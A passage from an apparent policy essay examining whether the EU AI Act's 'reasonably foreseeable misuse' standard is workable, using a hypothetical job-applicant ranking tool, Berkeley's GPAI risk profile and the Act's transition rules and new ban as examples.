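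Older systems get a further concession. If the toolmaker starts selling its software in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A toolmaker therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the tool.

The duty to document the foreseeable misuse of a high-risk system hasn't begun, so no authority can yet have fined a company for failing to do it. The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for four months, which is too short a time for a body of decisions to show how strictly it will judge a vague answer on the form. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the technical standards is continuing, and these standards may settle some of what the Act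 leaves open.

### Is "reasonably foreseeable" a workable standard?

A provider only has to consider behaviour that a sensible person in its position would expect. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. It tells developers of general-purpose models to identify foreseeable "uses, misuses, and abuses" by looking at past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. By the Act's test, ranking job applicants is plainly a foreseeable use of a language model, since BigScience had already put scoring people for employment out of scope for BLOOM in 2022.

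Critics can reply that the test rules out too little. If a model can attempt almost any task with text, almost any use of it is foreseeable, and the standard doesn't specify which of several thousand uses the developer should examine. The developer could choose using the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. But when specialists rated harms in the Farsight trial, they barely agreed on how likely or severe each one was. A provider and a regulator could disagree just as much, especially after an accident has made the harm look obvious.

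Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers document the options they considered for reducing risks and the reasons for their choices. If these records were dated, a regulator could judge a decision by what the developer knew at the time rather than by hindsight.

The worry about defensive lists is well founded, because parts of the Act reward them. A blanket sentence against high-risk uses can free a system's provider from having to help a new provider, and the threat of fines gives providers more reason to include one. Developers can also fill in the form with a list of prohibited uses instead of saying what the model is for. They already write broad disclaimers without these incentives.

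The Act provides some protection against this for high-risk systems. Instructions must be concise and clear as well as complete, so a provider that buried one serious danger among 300 remote ones would arguably break the rule. The provider must also assess misuses it has banned, since misuse is by definition something it didn't intend. The toolmaker must therefore still assess the risk that recruiters will read only the top ten applications, even if it tells them not to.

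The standard therefore seems workable for the ranking tool, whose maker has chosen a purpose and can study how recruiters behave. A general duty of this kind would require almost nothing of the language model's developer, and lawmakers were probably right not to impose one. It would have been better to require the developer to report how the model fails, which the developer can learn through testing, without predicting who will use the model.

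The ban that took effect on 2 December applies foresight to general-purpose systems in another way. It covers systems intended to make the banned material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account, including simple ways around the safeguards. This is much easier than predicting every way people might misuse a system, because lawmakers have already named the harm and the provider can check whether the safeguards prevent it. The same approach could work for other harms, but only after someone has recognised them.
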